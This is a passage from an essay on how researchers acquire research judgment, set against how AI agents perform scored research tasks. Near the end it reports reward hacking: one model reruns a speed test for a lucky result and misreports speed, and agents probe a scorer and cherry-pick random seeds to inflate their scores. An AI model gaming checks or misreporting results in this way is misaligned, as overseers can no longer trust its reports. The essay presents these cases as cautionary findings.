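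The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards of certainty. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single outcome, first for the coin and then for the researcher. Because the formula divides by the difference in accuracy, it takes a great many outcomes to detect a small advantage. The same formula gives the other results below, though it is only a rough guide when there are few outcomes.

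| How often the researcher picks the better project | Outcomes needed | Years needed at two projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 97 |
| 70% | 47 | 23.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

Researchers could confirm their own taste within a normal career only if it were exceptional. Ten completed projects would provide very little evidence that a researcher who is right 60% of the time is doing better than chance. That researcher would make at least six good choices out of ten about 63% of the time, but someone who is right half the time would do so about 38% of the time.

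Measuring improvement is even harder. If a researcher's accuracy rose from a known 60% to 65%, confirming the change by the same standard would take about 742 more outcomes.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone finds out which of the two projects was better. A researcher who chooses one and drops the other sees only one result, which doesn't show whether the other project would have done better. *rTaste* avoids this problem by including the experiments that the agent would have rejected.

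People can learn from less evidence than a statistical test would require. A researcher may drop a bad habit after a single failure, and may be right to do so. But knowing that a project failed does not show which habit was at fault, because the question might have been poor, the experiment badly designed or the timing unlucky. If researchers' taste improves substantially within a few years, they must be learning from much more than whether their projects succeed.

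### Learning from smaller decisions

A project contains many smaller decisions, and some have quick results. A researcher who predicts the outcome of one small experiment every working day will have checked 194 predictions in about nine months. The outcomes won't all be independent, but they still provide far more feedback than one or two finished projects.

Each result can also give more information than success or failure. In the invented project on school mathematics problems, the models trained on sorted problems scored 62%. If the group had predicted 70% beforehand and written down why, it would know that its prediction was 8 points too high, and looking at the individual answers might show the reason. For example, the models might have done well on algebra but failed every geometry problem, which would give the group a specific belief to correct.

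Feedback comes at different speeds for different kinds of judgment. A programmer may learn within minutes whether a guess about a bug was right. It may take days to learn whether an experiment was well designed, and weeks to learn whether it was wise to abandon a line of work. The value of a research question may remain unclear for years. People will therefore probably learn to debug programs and design experiments long before they learn to choose good questions, even if they have equal talent for all of these. If junior researchers choose questions poorly, this may be partly because everyone gets so little feedback on that skill.

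Researchers can also learn from projects they did not carry out. They can read the method of a published experiment, predict the results before looking at them, and get feedback within an afternoon. Papers are a biased source because failed projects are less likely to be published, and successful ones may still contain poor decisions. Belonging to a research group partly offsets this, since members also see colleagues' failures that never become papers.

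A supervisor's opinion of an idea comes even faster, but it can only be as good as the supervisor's judgment. AI safety researchers, for example, often disagree when they rate the same proposals.

Finally, understanding the subject can make some trials unnecessary. A researcher who knows that the training data contains copies of the test problems can distrust a score without first seeing dozens of misleading ones. Reasoning from such knowledge is slower than recognizing a pattern, but it can work in situations nobody has met before.

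Research gives people many kinds of decision to learn from. Price and colleagues interviewed 52 successful scientists and engineers about how they had solved an important problem in their own work, and identified the decisions they described. The same 29 kinds of decision recurred across very different fields. They included choosing which problem to work on, judging whether information was believable, looking for anomalies and asking whether the current approach was working. Experts relied heavily on knowledge of their own fields to make these decisions. For example, a biologist and an engineer both have to decide whether a surprising measurement is an error, but they need different knowledge to do so.

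The list is a useful description of research judgment, but it does not show how the experts learned to make these decisions or whether they made them well. The interviews covered problems that successful people had solved and did not include beginners. The experts may also have remembered their decisions as more deliberate than they were, since people often cannot accurately explain their choices.

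### Professors and undergraduates design experiments

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tested some of these decisions by giving professors and undergraduates the same research problem. It concerned the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. Participants read two theories of why this happens and had up to 40 minutes to find out whether either was correct.

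They did this with a computer program that simulated memory experiments. Participants could change six features of an experiment, such as the number of study sessions, the time between them and the type of memory test. They predicted the results, saw the simulated data and could then design another experiment. Four participants were professors who specialized in memory. Six were professors in other areas of psychology, and 30 were undergraduates from a range of subjects who had never taken a course in psychological research methods.

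The clearest difference was whether people remembered what the experiments were for. All 10 professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment, but only 10 of the 30 undergraduates did so while designing any experiment. Many of the other undergraduates seem to have changed one feature after another, roughly in the order they appeared on the screen. About a third of the undergraduates accepted or rejected at least one theory based only on personal opinion, even though they had just collected data on it.

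The professors also avoided comparisons that were unlikely to be informative, such as two study sessions against three, which the undergraduates often made. Both groups could usually tell whether a single feature affected memory, but the undergraduates had much more trouble when the effect of one feature depended on another. They also often saw patterns in random variation.

Schunn and Anderson separated skills that are useful throughout psychology, and often in other sciences, from those specific to memory research. Professors from other areas did as well as the memory specialists on the general skills, and far better than the undergraduates, but they did no better than the undergraduates on the specific skills. The specialists knew, for example, that the type of memory test could change the result. All four specialists correctly rejected the false theory, while a much smaller share of the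 other participants did.

Mathematical ability did not explain the general skills. Undergraduates with high scores on a mathematics admissions test did only slightly better overall than those with lower scores. This suggests that the professors learned these skills through training and research, although universities also hire professors who are good at research. Because the study included only ten professors, some of the differences Schunn and Anderson reported could easily have arisen by chance.

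The study included no PhD students, so it cannot show when researchers acquire these skills. Schunn and Anderson describe some evidence from a 1993 experiment, in which Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychology professors worked more systematically than graduate students, even when neither group specialized in taste. The non-specialist professors produced logical designs, but many of these designs would have failed for practical reasons that a specialist would have known. So PhD students, who were the experts at sorting textbook problems, were still behind their professors at designing a study.

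Both experiments support the common expectation that junior researchers get better at designing experiments and interpreting results. They provide no evidence on whether junior researchers get better at choosing questions, because the experimenters supplied the questions. Schunn and Anderson's program also gave participants their results immediately, which made learning much easier than it is in most laboratories.

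### Does more practice make better researchers?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued in 1993 that expert performance comes largely from deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve a skill. They estimated that the best violinists in their study had practiced for more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. If the same were true of research, junior researchers' judgment would depend mainly on how many hours they had practiced.

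*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies, with more than 11,000 participants, to measure how closely deliberate practice is related to performance across many activities. The average correlation was 0.35, which means that practice could account for 12% of the differences in performance between people (the correlation squared). The share was 26% in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions.

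Macnamara and colleagues also rated how predictable each activity was. Practice accounted for 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition, since people can learn more from repetition when similar actions have similar results. Choosing research questions is probably one of the less predictable activities.

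Practice may still be useful in professional work. The estimate for the professions rests on seven correlations and 321 people, so it is very uncertain. It also measures how much of the difference between people practice accounts for, not how much each person improves. If every PhD student practiced for the same five years and became a far better researcher, practice would account for none of the differences between them.

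Practice is also difficult to measure. In studies that interviewed people about their past practice, it appeared to account for 20% of the differences in performance, but in studies that used logs, only 5%. Ericsson (2016) criticized the same group's later analysis of sports, which used the same procedure, partly because 9 of its 52 estimates did not measure practice alone. The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but hours of experience are a poor substitute for checking what someone has learned.

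### Senior academics forecast no better

If experience improves research taste, senior researchers should be better than junior ones at predicting how experiments will turn out. DellaVigna and Pope tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), using an experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker received one of 18 sets of instructions, which offered different payments or other encouragement, such as a comparison with other people's scores.

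DellaVigna and Pope gave 208 academic economists and psychologists the results for three of the experiment's 18 versions and asked them to forecast the average score in the other 15. Many of these academics were experts in the theories behind the experiment. PhD students, undergraduates, business students and online workers also forecast these scores.

The average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. But seniority did not help. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with many citations did no better than those with few. Having written a paper on the idea behind a particular version did not help either, and the data were precise enough to rule out even a 5% reduction in error from it.

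PhD students forecast the scores about as accurately as the academics and were better at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse at forecasting the scores, mostly because they consistently guessed too low, but they ranked the versions about as well as the academics did. Ranking is arguably closer to research taste, because a researcher usually needs to know which idea will work best rather than its exact score.

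The result is limited because pressing keys is an artificial task that requires little specialized knowledge, and most people spent only a few minutes on their forecasts. Senior academics might do better in fields where details matter more, or at deciding which experiments are worth running, which takes more than predicting outcomes accurately.

Still, this study complicates the comparison with agents, which usually assumes that juniors have less taste than seniors. The PhD students' forecasts were at least as good as the professors', so an agent that did no better than the professors would have done no better than the students either.

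Past accuracy was a much better guide to who would forecast well than seniority was. People who did well on one forecast tended to do well on the others, especially outside the group of academics. DellaVigna and Pope used past accuracy, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, whose forecasts were about 15% more accurate than the academics'. The academics had instead expected the most-cited experts to be more accurate than their colleagues and PhD students to be less accurate.

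Neither this study nor Schunn and Anderson's followed the same people through their careers, so they cannot show directly how judgment develops. But their results fit what Kahneman and Klein would predict. Professors, who have designed many experiments and seen which designs gave clear answers, were far better at design than undergraduates. Academics seldom write down forecasts of experimental results, so they rarely find out how accurate they are, and years of experience seemed to make no difference to how well they forecast. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that academics could improve a good deal if they made more forecasts and learned how each turned out.

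## How students become independent researchers

Researchers learn from one another as well as from practice and feedback. A doctoral student usually joins a working group, starts on a problem that a supervisor has chosen, and makes more of the decisions over several years. Four features of this apprenticeship matter for a comparison with agents: students learn judgment from routine work, supervisors hand over responsibility in steps, students carry lessons from one project to the next, and many students never become independent.

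### Learning that experiments fail

Undergraduate experiments nearly always work, because teachers choose them for that reason. Drawing on interviews with doctoral students and their supervisors in the natural sciences, the sociologists Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson reported in 2001 that new doctoral students are often shocked when their own experiments fail. The students gradually learn that failure is normal and pick up the craft skills that make equipment work. They leave most of the failures out when they write up their results, so newcomers who read their papers get a misleading picture of how the work went.

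*The Transition to Independent Research* (Lovitts, 2008) reports similar accounts from 55 professors in 14 discussion groups at two American universities. The professors came from seven disciplines and had supervised an average of 15 dissertations each. A physicist said a researcher could easily spend 95% of the time on some projects getting nowhere. An engineer pointed out that a course problem always has an answer, and that students know it can't take too long to find, because otherwise the teacher would not have set the problem.

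Another engineer tells new students that they will understand very little at first, but that after working on various projects they will see how things fit together and have a better sense of which moves are right. Routine work can teach judgment in this way. A student who spends months repairing an instrument learns what its faults look like in the data and may later recognize them in someone else's results. The supervisor assigned the repairs to get a measurement, and the training is a by-product. The evidence is mostly what supervisors remember, and neither study compared students who did the routine work with students who skipped it.

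### Knowledge that papers leave out

Some of what students learn in a laboratory is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines this as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Its main example is a measurement that laboratories outside Russia took about twenty years to repeat.

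The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

To measure the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, the experimenters hang a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and use a laser to time how quickly the vibration fades. If energy escapes through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the measured Q is too low. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group tried twenty more arrangements over three weeks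 and reached only about 20 million, at least partly because the crystal Chekhov had left with them was worse than he had thought. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of work they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

Chekhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, made of fine silk instead of steel wire, and he saved time by accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs. The Moscow group had already published that the thread needed a film of grease, but it could not put the right amount into words. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. With practice, a Glasgow physicist could look at the band of grease on the crystal and guess why a result was slightly low.

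The leader of the Glasgow group said that the most important lesson was patience. When several runs in one morning gave the same Q, the group used to be tempted to accept it, but the runs could agree because the same fault was draining energy every time. Chekhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed such a result. This was a lesson in judging when there was enough evidence.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on.

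| Kind of knowledge | Why papers leave it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Scientists keep it secret, or journals lack space for it | How good a vacuum the trial runs need |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not think to mention it, and the learner does not know to ask | How short the thread should be |
| Ostensive | Someone has to show it, because words and pictures are not enough | The right amount of grease |
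| Unrecognized | The expert does it without realizing that it matters | The properties of Stradivari's violin varnish |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking in grammatical sentences |

Better records could preserve much of the knowledge in the first two rows. Collins suggests that scientists report how many months and failed runs a result took, so that others know how long to keep trying. The other kinds of knowledge are harder to write down, although unrecognized knowledge can become explicit as a science advances.

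The Glasgow physicists were experienced researchers, so tacit knowledge is not only a problem for students. They also kept what they had learned. One physicist who had been present during Chekhov's visits later repeated the measurement at Stanford, using a crystal grown in America, with nobody from Moscow in the room.

Taste is harder to observe than technique, but some testimony suggests that it also passes from teacher to student. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. They agreed that formal knowledge was the least important thing they had gained from their teachers. They put more weight on seeing how an outstanding scientist thought and worked, and on acquiring high standards and a sense of which problems were important. These memories were often decades old, and the interviews left out anyone who learned the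 same taste from the same teacher but never won a prize.

### Who chooses the problem

Supervisors usually start a student on a problem with an established method and a likely answer, like the projects Schwartz considers suitable for second-year students. The student and supervisor then define a problem together, and eventually the student chooses one alone.

In the invented project on school mathematics problems, a supervisor might first tell a new student exactly which models to train. When the models trained on sorted problems do better, the supervisor could ask the student to think of other explanations and design a test of one. A year later, the student might propose the next question, and the supervisor would only comment on it. Handing over the small choices first limits the time lost to mistakes, since a poor test wastes a week of computing time but a poor dissertation topic can waste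 years. It also lets the supervisor see how the student reasons.

*Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* traced this change through the publications of 43 condensed matter physicists. As doctoral students, they worked in one problem area, which often had little connection with their later research. As postdocs, in temporary research positions after the doctorate, they entered several areas and abandoned those that yielded little. As professors, they had a more stable set of topics and led the work of students and postdocs. They therefore gained much of their experience of trying out research directions after the PhD.

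In *From apprentice to colleague*, Laudel and Gläser (2008) explain why the move to independence can take so long. They describe a researcher as having three careers at once: a series of jobs, a growing body of connected research, and a changing status among other scientists, from an apprentice who works under direction to a colleague who chooses problems independently. These careers can advance at different rates. For example, a new lecturer may have an independent post but still be finishing a former supervisor's project.

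In a pilot study of early-career researchers in Australia, Laudel and Gläser found that the transition from apprentice to colleague depended most on a successful PhD and a period devoted mainly to research before a normal academic job. The greatest obstacle was lack of time for research. They concluded that the transition was moving into the years between the PhD and the first academic post. In biomedical research, the whole preparation can take more than 12 years after a bachelor's degree, according to the National Academies' *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (2018).

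Supervisors disagree about how early to let students choose their own topics. A historian in one of Lovitts's groups refused to assign topics after watching a colleague do so and get one boring piece of work after another. In many laboratories, students cannot choose their own topics because the supervisor's grant pays for a particular project and its equipment.

Early independence is associated with later success in at least one large group. *Research independence* (2024), which covers all French PhD students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, reports that students who pursued research independent of their supervisors were more likely to start an academic career and, if they did, published more articles after the PhD. But *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* reports that, among 11,289 new biomedical professors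 in the United States, those whose research stayed closer to their advisers' had more success winning early funding and better research performance.

The findings may be compatible, since they concern different countries, fields and career stages. A new professor can also choose questions independently while staying within an adviser's subject. Neither finding shows that independence or closeness caused the success. Able students may be more willing to work independently, and a professor who continues an adviser's work may benefit from the adviser's contacts.

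### How much do students improve?

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) followed the same students for four years in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, which few studies of research skill have done. They recruited 336 people who began biology PhDs at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had worked on, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters who didn't know whose work it was scored it on 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls, analyzing data and considering other explanations for a result.

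The analysis covered 297 students. About 35% improved steadily, and another 13% declined before improving. About half stayed at a low level or got worse. So four years of training did not reliably produce measurable growth, even among students admitted to doctoral programs.

The researchers also asked students which people in their laboratories took part in various activities. Students' odds of improving steadily were 4.2 times as high if postdocs joined in the laboratory's discussions (plausible range 1.6 to 11.1). Odds differ from chances, so multiplying the odds by 4.2 would raise a 20% chance to about 51%, not 84%. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference by itself, and neither did the supervisors' activities.

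In interviews, students described postdocs who taught them techniques at the bench and gave them feedback on their work. A postdoc is often nearby when an experiment fails, while a supervisor may not hear about it until the next meeting. The result does not show that supervisors are unimportant, since they choose the postdocs and influence how the laboratory works. Any benefit from supervisors joining in discussions would also be hard to detect in a study like this if nearly all of them do.

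The scores have other weaknesses. By the fourth year, up to 57% of them were missing. A student's writing might also score lower one year because it was a different kind of document. Several of the 12 skills require judgment, but none of the scores measures whether the student's question was worth asking.

Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, looked for a different kind of learning in 6.1 million papers from 386 journals. In many sciences, the first author is a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last author is the senior researcher who guided it. Sekara and colleagues called a last author "new" if that person had never published in the journal before, and "chaperoned" if the person had published there only in a more junior position. They then calculated:

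*C* = (chaperoned authors ÷ new authors) ÷ (the same ratio after shuffling the order of names on each paper)

A *C* above 1 means that more new leaders had previously been junior authors than would be expected by chance. The average was 0.73 in mathematics, where authors usually list their names alphabetically, 0.91 in physics and 1.01 in chemistry. It was higher in medicine (1.21), biology (1.41) and multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* (1.68).

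A scientist who had published one paper in *Nature* as a junior author had about a 10% chance of later becoming a last author there. After four such papers, the chance was nearly 20%. In the specialist journal *Physical Review D*, it was 25% regardless of how many papers the scientist had published there as a junior author. *Nature* papers whose last author was new to the journal received about half as many citations over five years as those whose last author had published there before, as either a junior or a last author.

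Sekara and colleagues suggest that junior authors learn how to present a result to a particular journal's readers and how to deal with its editors. A student can use these skills on the next paper, but they are only a small part of research judgment. Another possible explanation for the figures is that someone with four papers in *Nature* probably worked in an unusually strong group, and may have been an unusually strong student to begin with. Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for good students finding good mentors, or for the many young authors who leave science.

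### Good students who never find a question

Lovitts studied why some students who excel in courses struggle with research. Professors in her study described straight-A students who could not come up with a dissertation topic. One biologist recalled a student who left the program. She was very good at doing A, B and C when told to, but hated being asked what should follow A. An economist was amazed at how many students could not tell a good idea from a bad one.

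Students without strong grades could still have good ideas. Another economist described a student with unremarkable coursework who explained that a concept from the economist's course could solve a puzzle in international economics. The economist had never heard of the puzzle, and specialists in international economics knew little about the concept.

Other students could produce ideas but could not tolerate uncertainty. A psychologist remembered one who was spectacular in the laboratory but would not run any experiment that wasn't perfect, and eventually left without a degree. Research judgment also includes knowing when an imperfect experiment is good enough, and years of exams with correct answers may give students little practice at this.

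Lovitts uses these accounts to describe three outcomes. Some students move easily into independent research and write original dissertations. Some struggle but finish an acceptable dissertation of no great interest. Others never finish. Earlier studies estimated that this happens to 15–25% of American students who have passed the exams required to begin a dissertation.

A completed PhD doesn't prove that someone can work independently. Several professors admitted that supervisors lower their standards or give so much help that weak students get through. One psychologist said of such students, "You feel like in the end you did it for them."

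An agent that carries out assigned tasks well but cannot find a worthwhile question would therefore resemble some students, but this would not support the development claim. The professors did not describe this pattern as a stage that everyone outgrows, and some of the students who fitted it never became independent researchers.

The professors may have been too quick to blame the students. Lovitts interviewed no students for this study, and a neglected student can look much like one without ideas. Some professors did blame negligent advisers. An engineer described students who were close to dropping out but became fairly good researchers after a few months of regular, sometimes daily, help.

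A shortage of faculty jobs also stops people from becoming independent. The number of new PhDs in the United States has grown much faster than the number of assistant professorships, according to the National Academies' *The Arc of the Academic Research Career* (2014), and many young scientists take postdoctoral positions in professors' laboratories instead. A postdoc may have excellent judgment and still spend years working on the professor's questions.

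### Learning or selection?

So many people leave that senior researchers may judge well partly because the weaker judges have gone. Average judgment would then improve with seniority even if nobody learned anything.

A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start research careers. Half of them pick the better of two projects 60% of the time, and the other half choose at random. Each makes ten such choices, and only those who get at least six right stay in research. About 32 of the 50 better judges would remain, along with about 19 of the other 50.

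| Stage | People remaining | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 55.0% |
| After 10 choices each | 51 | 56.3% |
| After 20 choices each | 27 | 57.4% |
| After 30 choices each | 15 | 58.3% |

Nobody in this example improves, but the 15 people who remain are better judges on average than the original 100. The gain is small given that 85 people have left. Project outcomes depend too much on luck to be a good guide for choosing researchers.

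Selection could work faster if supervisors and hiring committees judged people's reasoning directly, for instance by asking how they would investigate a strange result. It would work more slowly if people left for reasons unrelated to their judgment, such as a neglectful adviser or a lack of jobs. Grades do not seem to separate students who finish from those who leave. Lovitts cites several studies in which the two groups had similar grades.

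Of the 92 American Nobel laureates in Zuckerman's study, 48 had worked as students or junior colleagues under other laureates. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes more recent research which found that winners of many scientific prizes still tend to come from the laboratories of earlier winners. Great teachers may have passed on their judgment, but they could also pick the most promising students, and the most ambitious students sought them out. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show how much the teachers contributed.

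Schunn and Anderson's comparison of professors with undergraduates also mixes the effects of learning and selection, since professors are the few who stayed in research and won academic posts. To separate the two, researchers must follow the same people over time and include those who leave.

Feldon and colleagues came closest to doing this. About a third of the students improved steadily. Selection cannot explain why an individual student's scores rise, so this is evidence that some people learn. The evidence covers designing studies and interpreting results much better than choosing questions, for which selection may matter more.

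A supervisor who expects a new student to become an independent researcher may be thinking mainly of colleagues who did. A fairer test of that expectation would include everyone who started, even the students who stopped improving and those who left.

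## How agents carry out specified research tasks

Once someone has set the goal and the measure of success, agents can outperform even skilled researchers, probably partly because of how developers train the models. This training can make an agent much better at execution without teaching it the judgment that a student develops while learning to do the same work.

### Training with checkable rewards

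A language model is first trained to predict text, including large amounts of code and scientific writing. This teaches it what a working program looks like but does not test whether the programs it writes run. Developers therefore train it further, using rewards based on results that can be checked. They publish few details about their strongest models, but the basic method is well known.

The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and attempts it several times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. A program then scores every attempt, for example by running tests on the repaired code. Finally, the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In one common version, each attempt affects the weights in proportion to:

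*score of the attempt* − *average score of all attempts at that task*

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The model's weights change slightly before it starts another task. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights do not change. The model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes solves, and developers have to supply harder ones as it improves.

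A single score does not show which steps in an attempt were useful. Over many attempts, however, useful steps appear more often in the successes, so training strengthens them more than useless ones. Researchers also have trouble telling which steps helped in a finished project, but they may see only one or two outcomes a year, while a computer can score hundreds of repaired programs in minutes.

A training run with 10,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each would produce 160,000 scored attempts. A student who made one attempt an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 80 years to make that many. The feedback is also fast and unambiguous, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition require.

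### Making code run faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same assignment. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

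Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, but it does not report how far a person could get in a week or how long Claude worked. The result also comes from one assignment, which the company designed and scored itself. Still, the comparison is with a skilled researcher, and a beginner would presumably do worse, so "junior" would greatly understate Mythos Preview's ability on this task.

Mythos Preview also kept repeating a user's speed test to get a lucky measurement. That measurement was only about 1.4% faster than the typical one, so repeating tests could not explain a 52-fold improvement. The model could be extremely good at speeding up code and still misreport the speed.

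Agents have also improved at more ordinary assignments. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, a job supervisors often give new students. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because fixing other people's bugs requires keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind.

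These successes don't mean that agents can always work alone, since OpenAI's researchers often had to intervene even in longer tasks that succeeded.

### A research problem with a score

Making code faster requires little original research, but agents have also done well on an open research problem with a fixed scoring method. If AI systems become better than people at some kind of work, people may have to train them using judgments that are less reliable than the systems' own. Researchers study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one.

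In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, but its training examples came with answers from a weak model, which made mistakes. The agents had to find a training method that would overcome those mistakes. Their score was the share of a performance gap that the method recovered:

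*gap recovered* = (accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could share findings and code with the others. The agents proposed the methods, designed the experiments and analyzed the results themselves.

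One of their methods, which recovered 75%, used the strong model's internal representation of each example. If the strong model represented examples similarly but the weak model gave them different answers, some of those answers were probably wrong. The method used this and other signs to choose the more trustworthy half of the examples, then trained only on those. Wen and colleagues called the idea "alien", though they could understand it.

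The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the code for the researchers' methods. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and gave each agent a different general direction to explore. Nine agents given no direction improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

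The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. They found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. An agent that learns from scores doesn't need to distinguish a better method from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, unless the scoring is designed to take that difference into account.

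Cheating does not explain all of the improvement, because the best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

Supervisors often give new students a fixed sequence of steps, but in preliminary trials this made the agents perform worse. It led them to carry out a whole plan even when the plan depended on an untested assumption. Without fixed steps, they tended to run a quick, small test of the assumption first, as an experienced researcher might.

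A later project by Anthropic had more success with larger models. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and their methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those they had experimented on. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety scores and a perfect result. Anthropic's usual training, which produced the released version, closed 72%.

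The project also compared agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six of the researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best proposal performed only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The result is therefore better evidence that repeated attempts help than that the agents had better initial ideas.

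### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the reward can be checked especially strictly. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A proof that passes is correct, provided the checking software works and the theorem in the code is the intended one.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on a single line. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes up to any given size must stay close to a known estimate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and directed about sixty other agents. It proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up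 from a previous best of about 42%, but did not prove the full hypothesis.

Nobody had asked for this partial result. Anthropic says Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Supervisors hope students will learn to rescue something useful from a failed attempt in this way.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and confirmed that its final theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis.

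Alpöge guided this work much more than the employee had guided the attempt in August. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. He says Claude then contributed dozens of steps that amazed him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His published timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

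A mathematician chose the general approach, and Claude supplied much of the technical argument. This resembles supervising a student, except that a supervisor usually knows the techniques better than the student does. Schwartz was confident that he could have done Claude's physics calculation himself, but Alpöge has said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof.

No junior researcher's profile includes a result like this. The result could be misleading if companies announced only the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Alpöge's account of who did what is harder to check than the proof, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

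The proof also lacks the explanation that a supervisor would expect from a student. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version ran to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge thought most of it was probably unnecessary. He released only the code, which is almost unreadable for people. A checking program accepts a proof even if nobody understands it, whereas a doctoral student has to explain a proof to examiners.

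Other mathematical work from the same month was more routine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. The model also solved two open problems in black hole physics during the same round of testing.

### Why execution can improve without judgment

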